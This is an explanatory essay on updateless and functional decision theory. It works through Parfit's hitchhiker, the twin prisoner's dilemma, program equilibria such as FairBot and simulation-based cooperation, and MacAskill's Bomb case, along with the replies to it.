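Someone who takes this advice will later pay drivers when he could get away without paying. Parfit holds that each payment is irrational by the standard of self-interest, even though it was rational to become someone who makes such payments. He calls this "rational irrationality".

He defends the idea with a story based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. Giving in would not make the family safe, since the robber has reason to kill the witnesses. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. On any plausible theory, the man was rational to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

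In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit adds that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows its effects. The man's mad acts, such as burning manuscripts he wants to preserve, therefore do nothing to convince the robber. Parfit was replying to David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests.

Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the cases that are difficult for UDT. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, and he has made the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes herself into someone who always ignores threats, and lets him know. Threatening her is now pointless, so she is free. Then the bomber momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and they die.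 Parfit thinks it was rational for her to acquire the disposition, because it was almost certain to free her at little risk. But he thinks her refusal was irrational, since she knew it would be disastrous for her and better for no one.

She is in a mistake case, facing the threat only because the bomber forgot how she would respond. The automated trader in the blackmail example is in the same position when the researcher wrongly expects it to pay and releases the virus. The honest traveller in town is not in a mistake case, since the driver was right about her and her policy has just saved her life. Parfit still gives the same verdict on her payment. He allows that there may be other reasons to think keeping a costly promise is rational, but he denies that the advantage of being trustworthy is one of them.

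## Why does it cooperate with a copy of itself?

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, what the agent gets depends on someone who reasons exactly as she does, rather than on someone who predicts her, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares put an agent and her "psychological twin" in separate rooms, where they can't communicate and must each cooperate or defect. Each wants money only for herself. The table shows the agent's winnings, and the twin's are the same with the roles swapped.

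| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT treats her twin's choice as a fact she can't affect. Whatever her twin chooses, taking the extra money leaves her $1,000 better off, as it does with Newcomb's boxes, so she defects. Her twin defects for the same reason, and they leave with $1,000 each.

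A follower of UDT or FDT recognizes that the same reasoning is going on in both rooms, so either both twins will cooperate and she will get $1,000,000, or both will defect and she will get $1,000. She therefore cooperates. A follower of EDT also cooperates, because her own cooperation would be evidence that her twin will cooperate.

### Two runs of one program

The term "psychological twin" is vague, but it can be made exact if the agent is software. Suppose someone copies a deterministic program and runs the two copies so far apart that no signal could pass between them before both have chosen. Both receive the same inputs, so they return the same output unless a computer malfunctions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such cases to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one calculator show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 can be fairly sure that the other would show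 the same answer for that sum, though neither affects the other.

With exact copies, the two outcomes in which the choices differ can't happen, but CDT's calculation still includes them. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that her copy will defect. Under CDT, the expected value of cooperating is then $10,000 and that of defecting is $11,000. But no agent could average $10,000 by cooperating, because everyone who cooperates with an exact copy gets $1,000,000.

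A defender of CDT can answer that these figures are what the agent would get by cooperating given what her copy is going to do, which she can't change, and not forecasts of what cooperators earn. The defender can add that a deterministic program returns only one output on these inputs, so if it returns "defect", then "both cooperate" is as impossible as "one cooperates and the other defects".

That is true, and the same problem already arose with UDT's formula, which requires working out what would follow if a fixed program returned something else. Both theories have to suppose something false about at least one option, but they differ in what they hold fixed. CDT holds the copy's choice fixed and allows the two programs to give different outputs, whereas FDT holds fixed that they are the same program and lets the copy's choice vary with the agent's.

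The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines a double in the other half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at one here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the bird's death. He accepts that it isn't real causation, but thinks it guarantees an outcome just as well.

### Lewis's argument that this is Newcomb's problem

Leslie was partly answering the philosopher David Lewis (1979), who in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* argued that the two puzzles are one. In Lewis's telling, each prisoner may take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. If she leaves it, her partner receives $1,000,000. This produces the payoffs in the table, with taking the box as defection. Each prisoner's situation then comes down to three facts:

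1. She can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. She may also get $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She gets the $1,000,000 if and only if her partner leaves his $1,000.

The first two facts also hold in Newcomb's problem, but there the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand. Lewis turns this condition into the prisoner's third fact in steps. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the million depends on some process whose result could have justified one. One such process is building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy of her body, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, but the most readily available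 one is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. The agent then gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves their thousand.

Lewis argues that people who cooperate with a similar partner and people who take only box B hold the same opinion. His argument doesn't favour cooperation, and he would take the thousand in both problems, however similar the two prisoners were and however certain they were of choosing alike. If he is right, the twin case can't support UDT independently of Newcomb's problem, though it may make the same argument more intuitive.

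Some philosophers reject the identification. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that Lewis overlooks certain "epistemic asymmetries", or differences in what the parties know. The case for cooperating doesn't depend on this dispute, because one can calculate it directly from the payoffs.

### How alike must the twins be?

Let q be the probability that the twin's choice matches the agent's, whichever choice she makes. Cooperating then averages q × $1,000,000, and defecting averages q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better when 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005. If q is 99%, cooperators average $990,000 and defectors $11,000, the same as one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

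Lewis gives a more general threshold that allows the probability of a match to differ between the two choices. Cooperating has the higher expected value, as a follower of EDT would calculate it, when the average of the two probabilities exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Suppose the other prisoner cooperates 51% of the time when the agent does and 50% of the time when she doesn't. The average probability of a match is only 50.5%, but cooperating is worth $510,000 and defecting $501,000.

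The threshold is this low because a partner's cooperation is worth a thousand times what defecting gains. In a more ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the twins match with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting is worth 4 − 3q, so cooperating is better only if they match more than two thirds of the time. For a follower of UDT, q must also reflect logical dependence, and it is an open question whether people who are merely similar have enough of it.

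In the mistake case, the twin defects against a cooperator, perhaps because of a hardware fault. The cooperator gets nothing and the twin gets $1,001,000. If q is 99%, this happens to one cooperator in a hundred. She doesn't get the million she expected, but cooperating cost her only $1,000, which is what she would have earned by defecting too.

The cooperator also doesn't know about the deviation when she chooses, whereas the slave on Parfit's island refuses to hand over a coconut when she can already see that refusing will kill her. The cooperator takes a gamble with excellent odds and occasionally loses, as anyone following a conventional theory might. The mistake is therefore a weak objection to UDT in this case. Critics will instead question whether she is right to treat her twin's choice as varying with hers.

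### Nothing to update on

The traveller in the hitchhiker problem already knows that the driver has rescued her, so if she follows EDT she refuses to pay. An agent playing against her twin observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so her choice can still be evidence about the twin's, and EDT recommends cooperating. MacDermott and colleagues generalize this to any game where each player makes a single choice without observing anything first. In such games, refusing to update makes no difference to how an agent plays against her twin.

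Choosing the procedure in advance starts to matter once one twin can see what the other has done. Suppose a fair coin decides who chooses first, and the second twin sees the first one's choice. A follower of EDT who sees that her twin has cooperated will defect, since her twin's choice is no longer in doubt and defecting gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The first twin can foresee this and defects too, so they get $1,000 each.

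A follower of UDT whose prior goes back to before the coin toss compares policies for both positions. If her policy is to cooperate both when going first and after seeing cooperation, she gets $1,000,000 in either position. If her policy is to cooperate when going first but defect after seeing cooperation, she gets nothing when she goes first and $1,001,000 when she goes second, an average of $500,500. So she cooperates even after seeing her twin cooperate, much as the traveller pays after reaching town.

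### Why updateless CDT still defects

Updateless CDT leaves the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem but defects against a copy. MacDermott and colleagues use a causal graph to explain why. An agent's source code is a common cause of the rule that runs in her room and the rule that runs in her twin's, which is why the two rules match. When an agent who follows updateless CDT considers a different rule, she imagines an outside intervention that changes the rule in her own room after the copying. No arrow runs from her rule to her twin's, so her twin's stays the same. A rule of defecting therefore earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin's rule is, just as the act of defecting does under ordinary CDT.

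FDT's graph has an arrow from her rule to her twin's, because changing what her source code compiles into would change the rule in both rooms.

Suppose a programmer who follows CDT is still writing the code, before anyone has copied it, and wants the agent to earn as much as possible. If she writes code that cooperates, the copies in both rooms will cooperate and the agent will earn $1,000,000, whereas if she writes code that defects, it will earn $1,000. Her decision causes what both copies do, so according to CDT she should write code that cooperates. An agent that follows CDT and could rewrite its own code before the copying would have the same reason to make itself cooperate.

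So CDT recommends writing cooperative code before the copying and defecting after it, although the payoffs and the two rooms are the same. A causal decision theorist can accept this, because the programmer's decision causes what happens in both rooms, while the later agent's decision affects only its own room. FDT recommends cooperating at both times, but only because it counts the copy's output as depending on the agent's choice even though the choice doesn't cause it.

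### Programs that read each other

When players submit programs that can read each other's source code, every player is in something like the programmer's position. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) takes the idea from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, who proposed a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 used above, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one switches to any other program, her opponent's program defects and she can get at most 1. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a program equilibrium.

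Players can reach this result without a new decision theory, because each program is an input to the other, so a player's submission causally affects how her opponent's program plays. A follower of CDT who expects to face the copy-checking program will submit the same one. But two players who each submit a program that always defects are also in equilibrium, since neither can get more than 1 by changing alone. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to submit. An agent facing her twin doesn't have this problem under FDT, because the twins must make the same choice.

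Reading source code also makes unequal bargains possible. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any attainable result in which each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates, so the first averages 3.4 and the second 1.8. The second player accepts this because the first player's program would always defect against any other program.

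Copy-checking is fragile because it compares text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one program, such as an added comment, makes the two programs defect against each other. People who write programs independently would almost never produce the same text.

### Cooperation by proof

An obvious improvement is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if both players submit such a program, each run starts another and neither program ever returns an answer.

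*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is hard to guess what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each looks for a proof about the other, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It holds that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The argument, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, then runs as follows:

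1. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. The axioms can establish step 1, because it follows from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The result depends on which proof the program looks for. Oesterheld notes on AXRP that "cooperate" and "defect" are, logically, only labels. By the same argument, a program that defects if it can prove its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against itself.

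FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, because it responds to what a program does rather than how it is written. No program can search through every possible proof, but Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot still cooperates with itself if it checks only proofs up to a large enough length.

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot scores 3 when it could safely have scored 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the program that always cooperates. All these programs rely on proofs about their opponents' behaviour, and Cooper and colleagues warn that such proofs may be difficult or impossible for something like a large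 neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld's own program returns to running the opponent but avoids the endless loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the result.

Suppose ε is 5% and the program plays against itself. The first run has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and a 95% chance of simulating the other program. That simulation has the same 5% chance of cooperating without starting another, and so on. The chance that the chain stops after exactly k simulations is 0.95^k × 0.05. These chances add up to 1, so the chain eventually stops with probability 1. On average it takes (1 − ε) ÷ ε = 19 simulations, and it takes more than 100 less than 1% of the time. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the answer of the run it simulated, so both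 programs cooperate in the real game.

Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Here the earlier rounds are simulated.

An opponent that always defects gains something from the program's unprompted cooperation. It earns 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 when ε is 5%. It would have earned 3 by always cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability c averages 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c. This rises with c as long as ε is below two thirds, so always cooperating is the best reply. If ε is above two thirds, the program cooperates unprompted so often that always defecting is the best reply.

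Oesterheld's program also cooperates with opponents built on other principles. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that the program and FairBot cooperate with each other. It also cooperates with PrudentBot, provided that PrudentBot's second test allows for the small chance that an opponent cooperates with a defector. The copy-checking program isn't compatible with any of these programs.

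With three players, the method's simulations can multiply without end. If a program simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is below one half. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide in advance how many rounds of simulation to run, and passes on a shortened sequence so that the programs it simulates run fewer. With shared random numbers, simulation can sustain any attainable result that gives every player strictly more than she could secure on her own. Cooper and colleagues prove that without them, no program that relies on simulation can reach every result that Tennenholtz's copy-checkers can.

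## Why does it take the box with the bomb when the predictor has erred?

When the honest traveller pays the driver, she gives up $1,000 just after her policy has saved her life. When an agent cooperates with a twin who defects, she doesn't know about the defection at the time. By contrast, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which the agent's policy has brought her no benefit and she knows exactly what she will lose by following it.

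He calls the case Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. He put a bomb in Left if he forecast that she would take Right, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take Left. His error rate is one in a trillion trillion. He left a note saying that he had forecast Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

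The agent is also the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows she will never again meet anyone or face a choice that someone has predicted. This removes the usual reasons for sticking to a policy that harms her, such as protecting her reputation or deterring future blackmailers.

In MacAskill's version, the predictor plants the bomb in Left when he forecasts Right, so agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. Some retellings reverse this rule. Taking Left would then almost always be fatal, and no theory would recommend it.

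Followers of CDT and EDT both take Right, because the bomb is in Left and paying $100 is better than dying. In MacAskill's reconstruction of FDT's reasoning, the agent should take Left because if her algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the predictor's simulation. There would then be no bomb, and she would save $100. UDT also recommends Left, based on a comparison of policies.

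### What the two policies cost

The comparison depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. We assume that she saw the same note, and leave aside for now whether such a note could be informative. Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrites the case to make this assumption explicit. In his version the boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left.

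Any sensible agent who knows Left is empty takes it for free, so the two policies worth comparing differ only in what she does when it contains a bomb. Let e be the predictor's error rate, which is the same for both policies, and let D be the cost of burning to death, with dollars standing for utility as before.

If her policy is to take Left even when it holds the bomb, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves Left empty, so she pays nothing. With probability e he errs and she burns, so her average loss is e × D. If her policy is to take Right when Left holds the bomb, he almost always plants the bomb and she pays $100. With probability e he mistakenly leaves Left empty and she takes it for free, so her average loss is $100 × (1 − e).

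Left is therefore the better policy when e × D is less than $100 × (1 − e), that is, when e is below 100 ÷ (D + 100). Suppose D is $10 million.

| Predictor's error rate | Average cost of Left | Average cost of Right | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $99 | Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $99.99 | Right |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | just under $100 | Left |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | far less than a cent | just under $100 | Left |

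UDT takes Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 forecasts. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is accurate enough to make leaving the $1,000 the better policy in the transparent-box problem, but far too inaccurate to make Left the better policy here. Even if the predictor errs only once in 10,000 forecasts, a follower of UDT pays the $100.

How rare the predictor's errors must be depends on what the agent stands to lose. The automated trader in the blackmail example would lose $150 million by refusing and $100 million by paying. By the same calculation, refusing is its better policy as long as the researcher is wrong less than 40% of the time. In Bomb, the possible loss is 100,000 times the payment, so the predictor has to be correspondingly more accurate.

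MacAskill's predictor easily meets this standard. At the predictor's error rate, Left is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than about 100 trillion trillion dollars, a figure Casper also gives. If she had faced Bomb once a second since the Big Bang, the chance that the predictor had erred even once would be less than one in two million.

An agent who would not accept any chance of burning, however tiny, to save $100 would take Right at any error rate above zero. UDT allows for such preferences, but few people have them. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a much larger risk of dying in a fire.

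The figures also depend on the agent having no doubts about the predictor. Suppose her prior includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is a fraud who plants a bomb whatever he forecasts. A policy of taking Left then costs her about $1,000 on average, so she should take Right. One reader of MacAskill's post argues that an agent who saw the note should conclude she had probably been misinformed about the predictor, and take Right. UDT also recommends Right if she already gave that suspicion enough weight in her prior. A real person would nearly always have enough doubt, so UDT would hardly ever recommend Left outside a thought experiment that rules such doubts out.

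### The defence by rarity

Most defenders of FDT accept that the agent should take Left in Bomb as MacAskill describes it. Casper points out that an agent whose source code takes Left keeps her $100 in all but a minuscule fraction of cases. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a writer who uses the name Heighn grants that an agent who sees the bomb could save her life by paying $100, but replies that someone whose theory requires her to take Left "virtually never" ends up in that situation.

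Suppose a trillion trillion agents have each policy. Among those who would take Left, on average one finds a bomb and burns, while the rest pay nothing. Among those who would take Right, on average one finds Left empty because the predictor erred, while the rest pay $100 each. With D at $10 million, the agents who would take Left lose $10 million in total, and those who would take Right lose about 100 trillion trillion dollars.

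The critic Matthew Adelstein (2026), who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, writes in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that followers of CDT and EDT end up with more utility in this situation. That is true, but the comparison is between nearly everyone with the second policy and the one unlucky agent with the first. It is the right comparison only if what matters is how agents do once they have seen the bomb.

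Schmied imagines an agent who panics at the sight of the bomb, then works out what she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. She sees that she would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to avoid a small but nearly certain cost. She weeps, curses the predictor and reaches for the safe box, but stops because taking it would betray her past self. She takes Left, the box with the bomb, and dies. Schmied hopes that loyalty to an earlier commitment makes her choice easier to understand, but admits that it remains counterintuitive and that whether anyone could go through with it is an open question.

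### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill objects to taking Left because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should take the act that yields the most. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, so he thinks this agent doesn't need it and can just compare the results, which here are losing $100 and burning to death. He regards the principle as a basic constraint on any plausible decision theory.

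One might object that nobody should ever be completely certain about any fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could be written for near certainty. That principle would still favour Right. If the agent were only 99% sure that the bomb was there, taking Left would cost her $9.9 million on average. Left would be the better choice only if she thought the chance of a bomb was below 1 in 100,000.

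That is almost exactly the threshold for the predictor's error rate, because both sides weigh $100 against some chance of losing $10 million. They disagree about which chance matters. A follower of UDT uses the probability, judged before the forecast, that an agent with her policy will meet a bomb, which is one in a trillion trillion. MacAskill uses the probability, given the note, that the box contains a bomb, which is 1 or close to it.

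This is why Adelstein thinks the rarity of the case is irrelevant. The agent has read the note, so she already knows she is unlucky. If a theory of rational choice must give the right answer in every case, one wrong answer refutes it, however rare the case. Defenders have told him that it is unfair to say she burns for no benefit, since she benefits from having a procedure that takes Left. He answers that she knows taking Left now will bring her nothing.

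The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, believes the two sides mean different things by a decision problem. Suppose someone put a bomb in Left and charged $100 for Right without predicting anything. A follower of UDT would take Right, like everyone else. Followers of CDT or EDT see this as the same problem as Bomb, because the boxes and the results of taking them are the same, but Demski says followers of FDT see it as a radically different one, because the agent's choice no longer has anything to do with how the bomb got there.

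Demski argues that a decision problem should include a well-specified process for putting agents into the situation it describes, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. He notes that this is standard in game theory. If we draw Bomb as a branching game with a single player, the strategy with the highest average payoff includes taking Left. The argument for Right also requires subgame optimality, which means that a strategy must be the best one from each later point in the game onward. MacAskill can accept this description and still insist on subgame optimality, since the agent really is at one of those later points.

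### Planes, gamblers and lottery tickets

Defenders often use analogies to explain why the agent's death doesn't count against her policy. The commenter Vaniver compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. Demski compares it to the complaint of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and says the bet no longer looks rational.

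Both examples show that a good choice can turn out badly. But the passengers boarded and the gambler bet before they knew the outcome, whereas the agent in Bomb chooses after reading the note. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash and boards anyway because flying is usually safe. Under UDT, she wouldn't board, because her willingness to board a doomed plane doesn't make other flights safer. The best policy is to fly unless she knows that the plane will crash.

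The rarity of the error therefore justifies taking Left only if the agent's safety in the other cases depends on what it would do in the fatal one. In Bomb it does, because the predictor leaves Left empty only for agents he expects to take it even if they see a bomb.

A reader of Adelstein's post used a lottery as the example instead. A ticket costs $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of winning $1 million. The buyer doesn't know it, but this ticket will win. The reader argues that if a single rare case could refute a policy, this one would prove that people should buy such tickets.

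The analogy fails because the buyer doesn't know that her ticket will win. If she knew, she should buy it, and UDT implies the same, since "buy only if I know that the ticket will win" is an excellent policy. To make the lottery like Bomb, we have to add a predictor who gives $100 to anyone he expects to turn down a ticket they know will win. Suppose also that the chance of ever being offered such a ticket is one in a trillion trillion. A policy of turning it down then gains almost exactly $100 on average. A follower of UDT who is offered the winning ticket therefore refuses it, and gives up a million dollars that she could have had for $100.

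Anyone who finds it absurd to take the bomb will probably find this absurd too. But the repaired lottery involves no fire or death, so it suggests that the objection doesn't come only from the horror of MacAskill's example.

Another reader of MacAskill's post thinks the horror does distort people's judgment. This reader says most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. A fairer test would replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and let the predictor err more often. Left is then the better policy whenever the predictor's error rate is below 1 in 11. At 1 in 100, Left costs $10 on average and Right costs $99. The agent's choice looks less mad with these stakes, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because she pays $1,000 when she knows she could pay $100.

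### A loss that isn't rare

Adelstein also gives an example in which the loss is common. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each sleeper to guess whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He wakes only the people he expects to do it. Waking is very good for the sleeper.

If W is the value of waking and C is the harm of losing the leg, a policy of cutting it off is worth 0.999 × (W − C) on average, and a policy of keeping it is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy unless C exceeds about 99.9% of W. So a follower of UDT who wakes up will cut off her leg thirty years later. Adelstein thinks this is crazy because by then she is already awake.

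We can't excuse this loss as rare, because nearly everyone who has the policy suffers it. The predictor was also right about the agent, so her loss doesn't come from a mistaken prediction. She is like the traveller who pays the driver after reaching town, except that she gives up far more and nobody receives it. Someone who rejects cutting off the leg because the sleeper is already awake should, for the same reason, reject paying the driver because the traveller is already in town. Someone who accepts both can say that the agent's policy gave her decades of waking life, but can't say that the agent in Bomb got any such benefit from hers.

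Guaranteed Payoffs does forbid the traveller to pay, as several commenters on MacAskill's post point out. Vaniver adds an example with small stakes, in which a good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, his $2 against her $1. Whoever loses can pay up or back out, but the predictor will pay only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. She calls heads and the coin lands tails. Under Guaranteed Payoffs she backs out, since paying would only make her $1 poorer. But with that policy she will never win anything from him, while an agent who pays her losses makes an average of 50 cents per bet.

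These examples show that living by the principle can leave an agent worse off, which MacAskill doesn't deny. Like Parfit, he holds that a good disposition can lead to irrational acts. Bomb is still a harder case for UDT than the bet. In the bet, a fair coin determines whether the agent loses one dollar or wins two. In Bomb, she dies because the predictor made a mistake and she followed a policy that would otherwise have saved her $100.

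### Refusing a ransom

In July 2026 the decision theorist Stuart Armstrong defended the policy of taking Left by comparing Bomb to a ransomware attack, which resembles the earlier blackmail example. A criminal encrypts a company's data and demands $100 to restore it, but he attacks only if he predicts that the company will pay.

The attack corresponds to the bomb, paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. Once in a trillion trillion times, the criminal wrongly attacks a company that refuses, and the company loses its data. Armstrong accepts this loss because the policy does well everywhere else, and game theorists are used to strategies that lose in some situations to gain in others. A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly cites nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens to retaliate for an attack even though retaliating would by then do it no good.

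To make this comparison, Armstrong had to give the predictor a motive. A refusal hurts his criminal in several ways, including wasted effort, bad publicity and police attention, so the criminal has a reason to leave alone companies that would refuse. MacAskill's predictor has no stake in the outcome. He follows a rule about where to put bombs and is dead by the time the agent chooses.

The added motive doesn't change UDT's calculation, which requires only that the bomb's presence depend on the agent's policy, but it may greatly affect how reasonable refusal seems. Companies have good causal reasons to refuse ransoms, because paying may invite further attacks and helps fund attacks on others. Even a follower of CDT can consider those reasons. MacAskill excluded them by making his agent the last person in the universe.

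A closer parallel would be a case where the company is about to close for good, there are no other possible victims, and the criminal has died, leaving behind a system that will restore the data for $100. Refusing can no longer deter anyone. A follower of UDT still refuses if the criminal predicted accurately enough, but the usual reasons for resisting extortion no longer apply. Adelstein thinks it is rational to pay even an ordinary blackmailer who predicts reliably, though he grants that it is better to be someone who doesn't give in.

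## Could the agent who sees the bomb be the one inside the prediction?

MacAskill's predictor simulated the agent, so two agents may have faced the same choice, one real and one simulated. Some defenders of FDT argue that the agent can't tell which one she is, and so can't be sure that taking Left will kill her. Whether this reply works depends on what the simulated agent saw.

### What the simulated agent saw

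A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that the note announcing a bomb in Left (the bomb note) makes the predictor's task circular. To forecast what the agent will do, he has to know which note she will read, but which note he leaves depends on his forecast. He could avoid this circularity in at least three ways.

The predictor might simulate the agent with no note and no bomb in view. If she would take Left in that situation, he leaves Left empty. His forecast doesn't depend on what she would do after reading a bomb note, so she can safely plan to take Right if she ever reads one. With that plan she pays $100 only when he errs, an average loss of e × $100, where e is his error rate. If she planned to take Left even then, her average loss would be e × D, where D is the loss from burning to death, and she would gain nothing. UDT therefore recommends Right, as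 CDT and EDT do.

The predictor might instead write the bomb note in advance, show it to the simulated agent, and leave it for the real one whatever the simulated agent does. As a reader of Adelstein's post observes, the note then contains no information about the bomb, because the predictor wrote it before he knew whether he would plant one. Every agent reads the note, which is false for all but one in a trillion trillion of those who would take Left and true for almost all of those who would take Right. The expected loss from each policy is the same as in the earlier calculation, so UDT recommends Left. But if the note is the agent's only evidence, she isn't certain that there is a bomb, and Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

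Finally, the predictor might look for a note that would come true. The same reader suggests a predictor who first simulates the agent reading the bomb note. If she takes Right in the simulation, he plants the bomb and leaves that note. If she takes Left, he instead tries a note saying that Left is empty. An agent who would take Left sees a bomb note only if the predictor has made a mistake, and then the bomb really is there. An agent who would take Right sees one almost every time and pays $100. Left is still the better policy, and this time the note is accurate. MacAskill's objection depends on a predictor like this one.

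The search can fail if the agent is contrary enough. She might find no note, a note forecasting Left, or a note forecasting Right, and she can take Left or Right in each case, so she has eight possible policies. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 post, considers an agent who takes Left if there is no note and otherwise does the opposite of what the note forecasts. A predictor who always left her an honest note would always be wrong about her. To keep his error rate at one in a trillion trillion, he must almost always leave her no note or a false one.

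### Forecasting what will happen and what would happen

Armstrong, who compared Bomb to a ransomware attack, distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A "straight" predictor forecasts what will happen and does nothing visible in response. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem is straight, because the agent can't see whether he has filled box B. A "counterfactual" predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. If the boxes are transparent, for example, he predicts what she would do if she saw that B was full, which never happens if he leaves it empty. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and the predictor in counterfactual mugging are also counterfactual.

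Armstrong argues that a straight predictor can't leave an informative note. He forecasts what the agent will do in the situation she will actually face. The note is part of that situation, so he has to write it before he makes the forecast and then decides about the bomb. A counterfactual predictor can work out what she would do if she read a certain note, and then use the answer to decide whether to leave that note.

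Another commenter on the 2025 post says the agent's choice should depend on what the note means. If it means that the predictor expected her to take Right whatever she read, he has malfunctioned, and she should take Right. If it means that he expected her to take Right after reading this very note, she should take Left, because her response to the note is what he was forecasting.

### Real or simulated?

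If the predictor simulated the agent reading the bomb note, the simulated agent read the same note as the real one and reasoned about it in the same way. The 2025 post therefore rejects MacAskill's claim that an agent who takes Left knows she will burn. It compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a coin toss. She can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it gains her $4,950 on average. It is pointless to ask what she should do if the coin landed tails, since she can't tell how it landed. According to the post, the agent in Bomb also can't tell whether she is real, and if she is simulated, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box.

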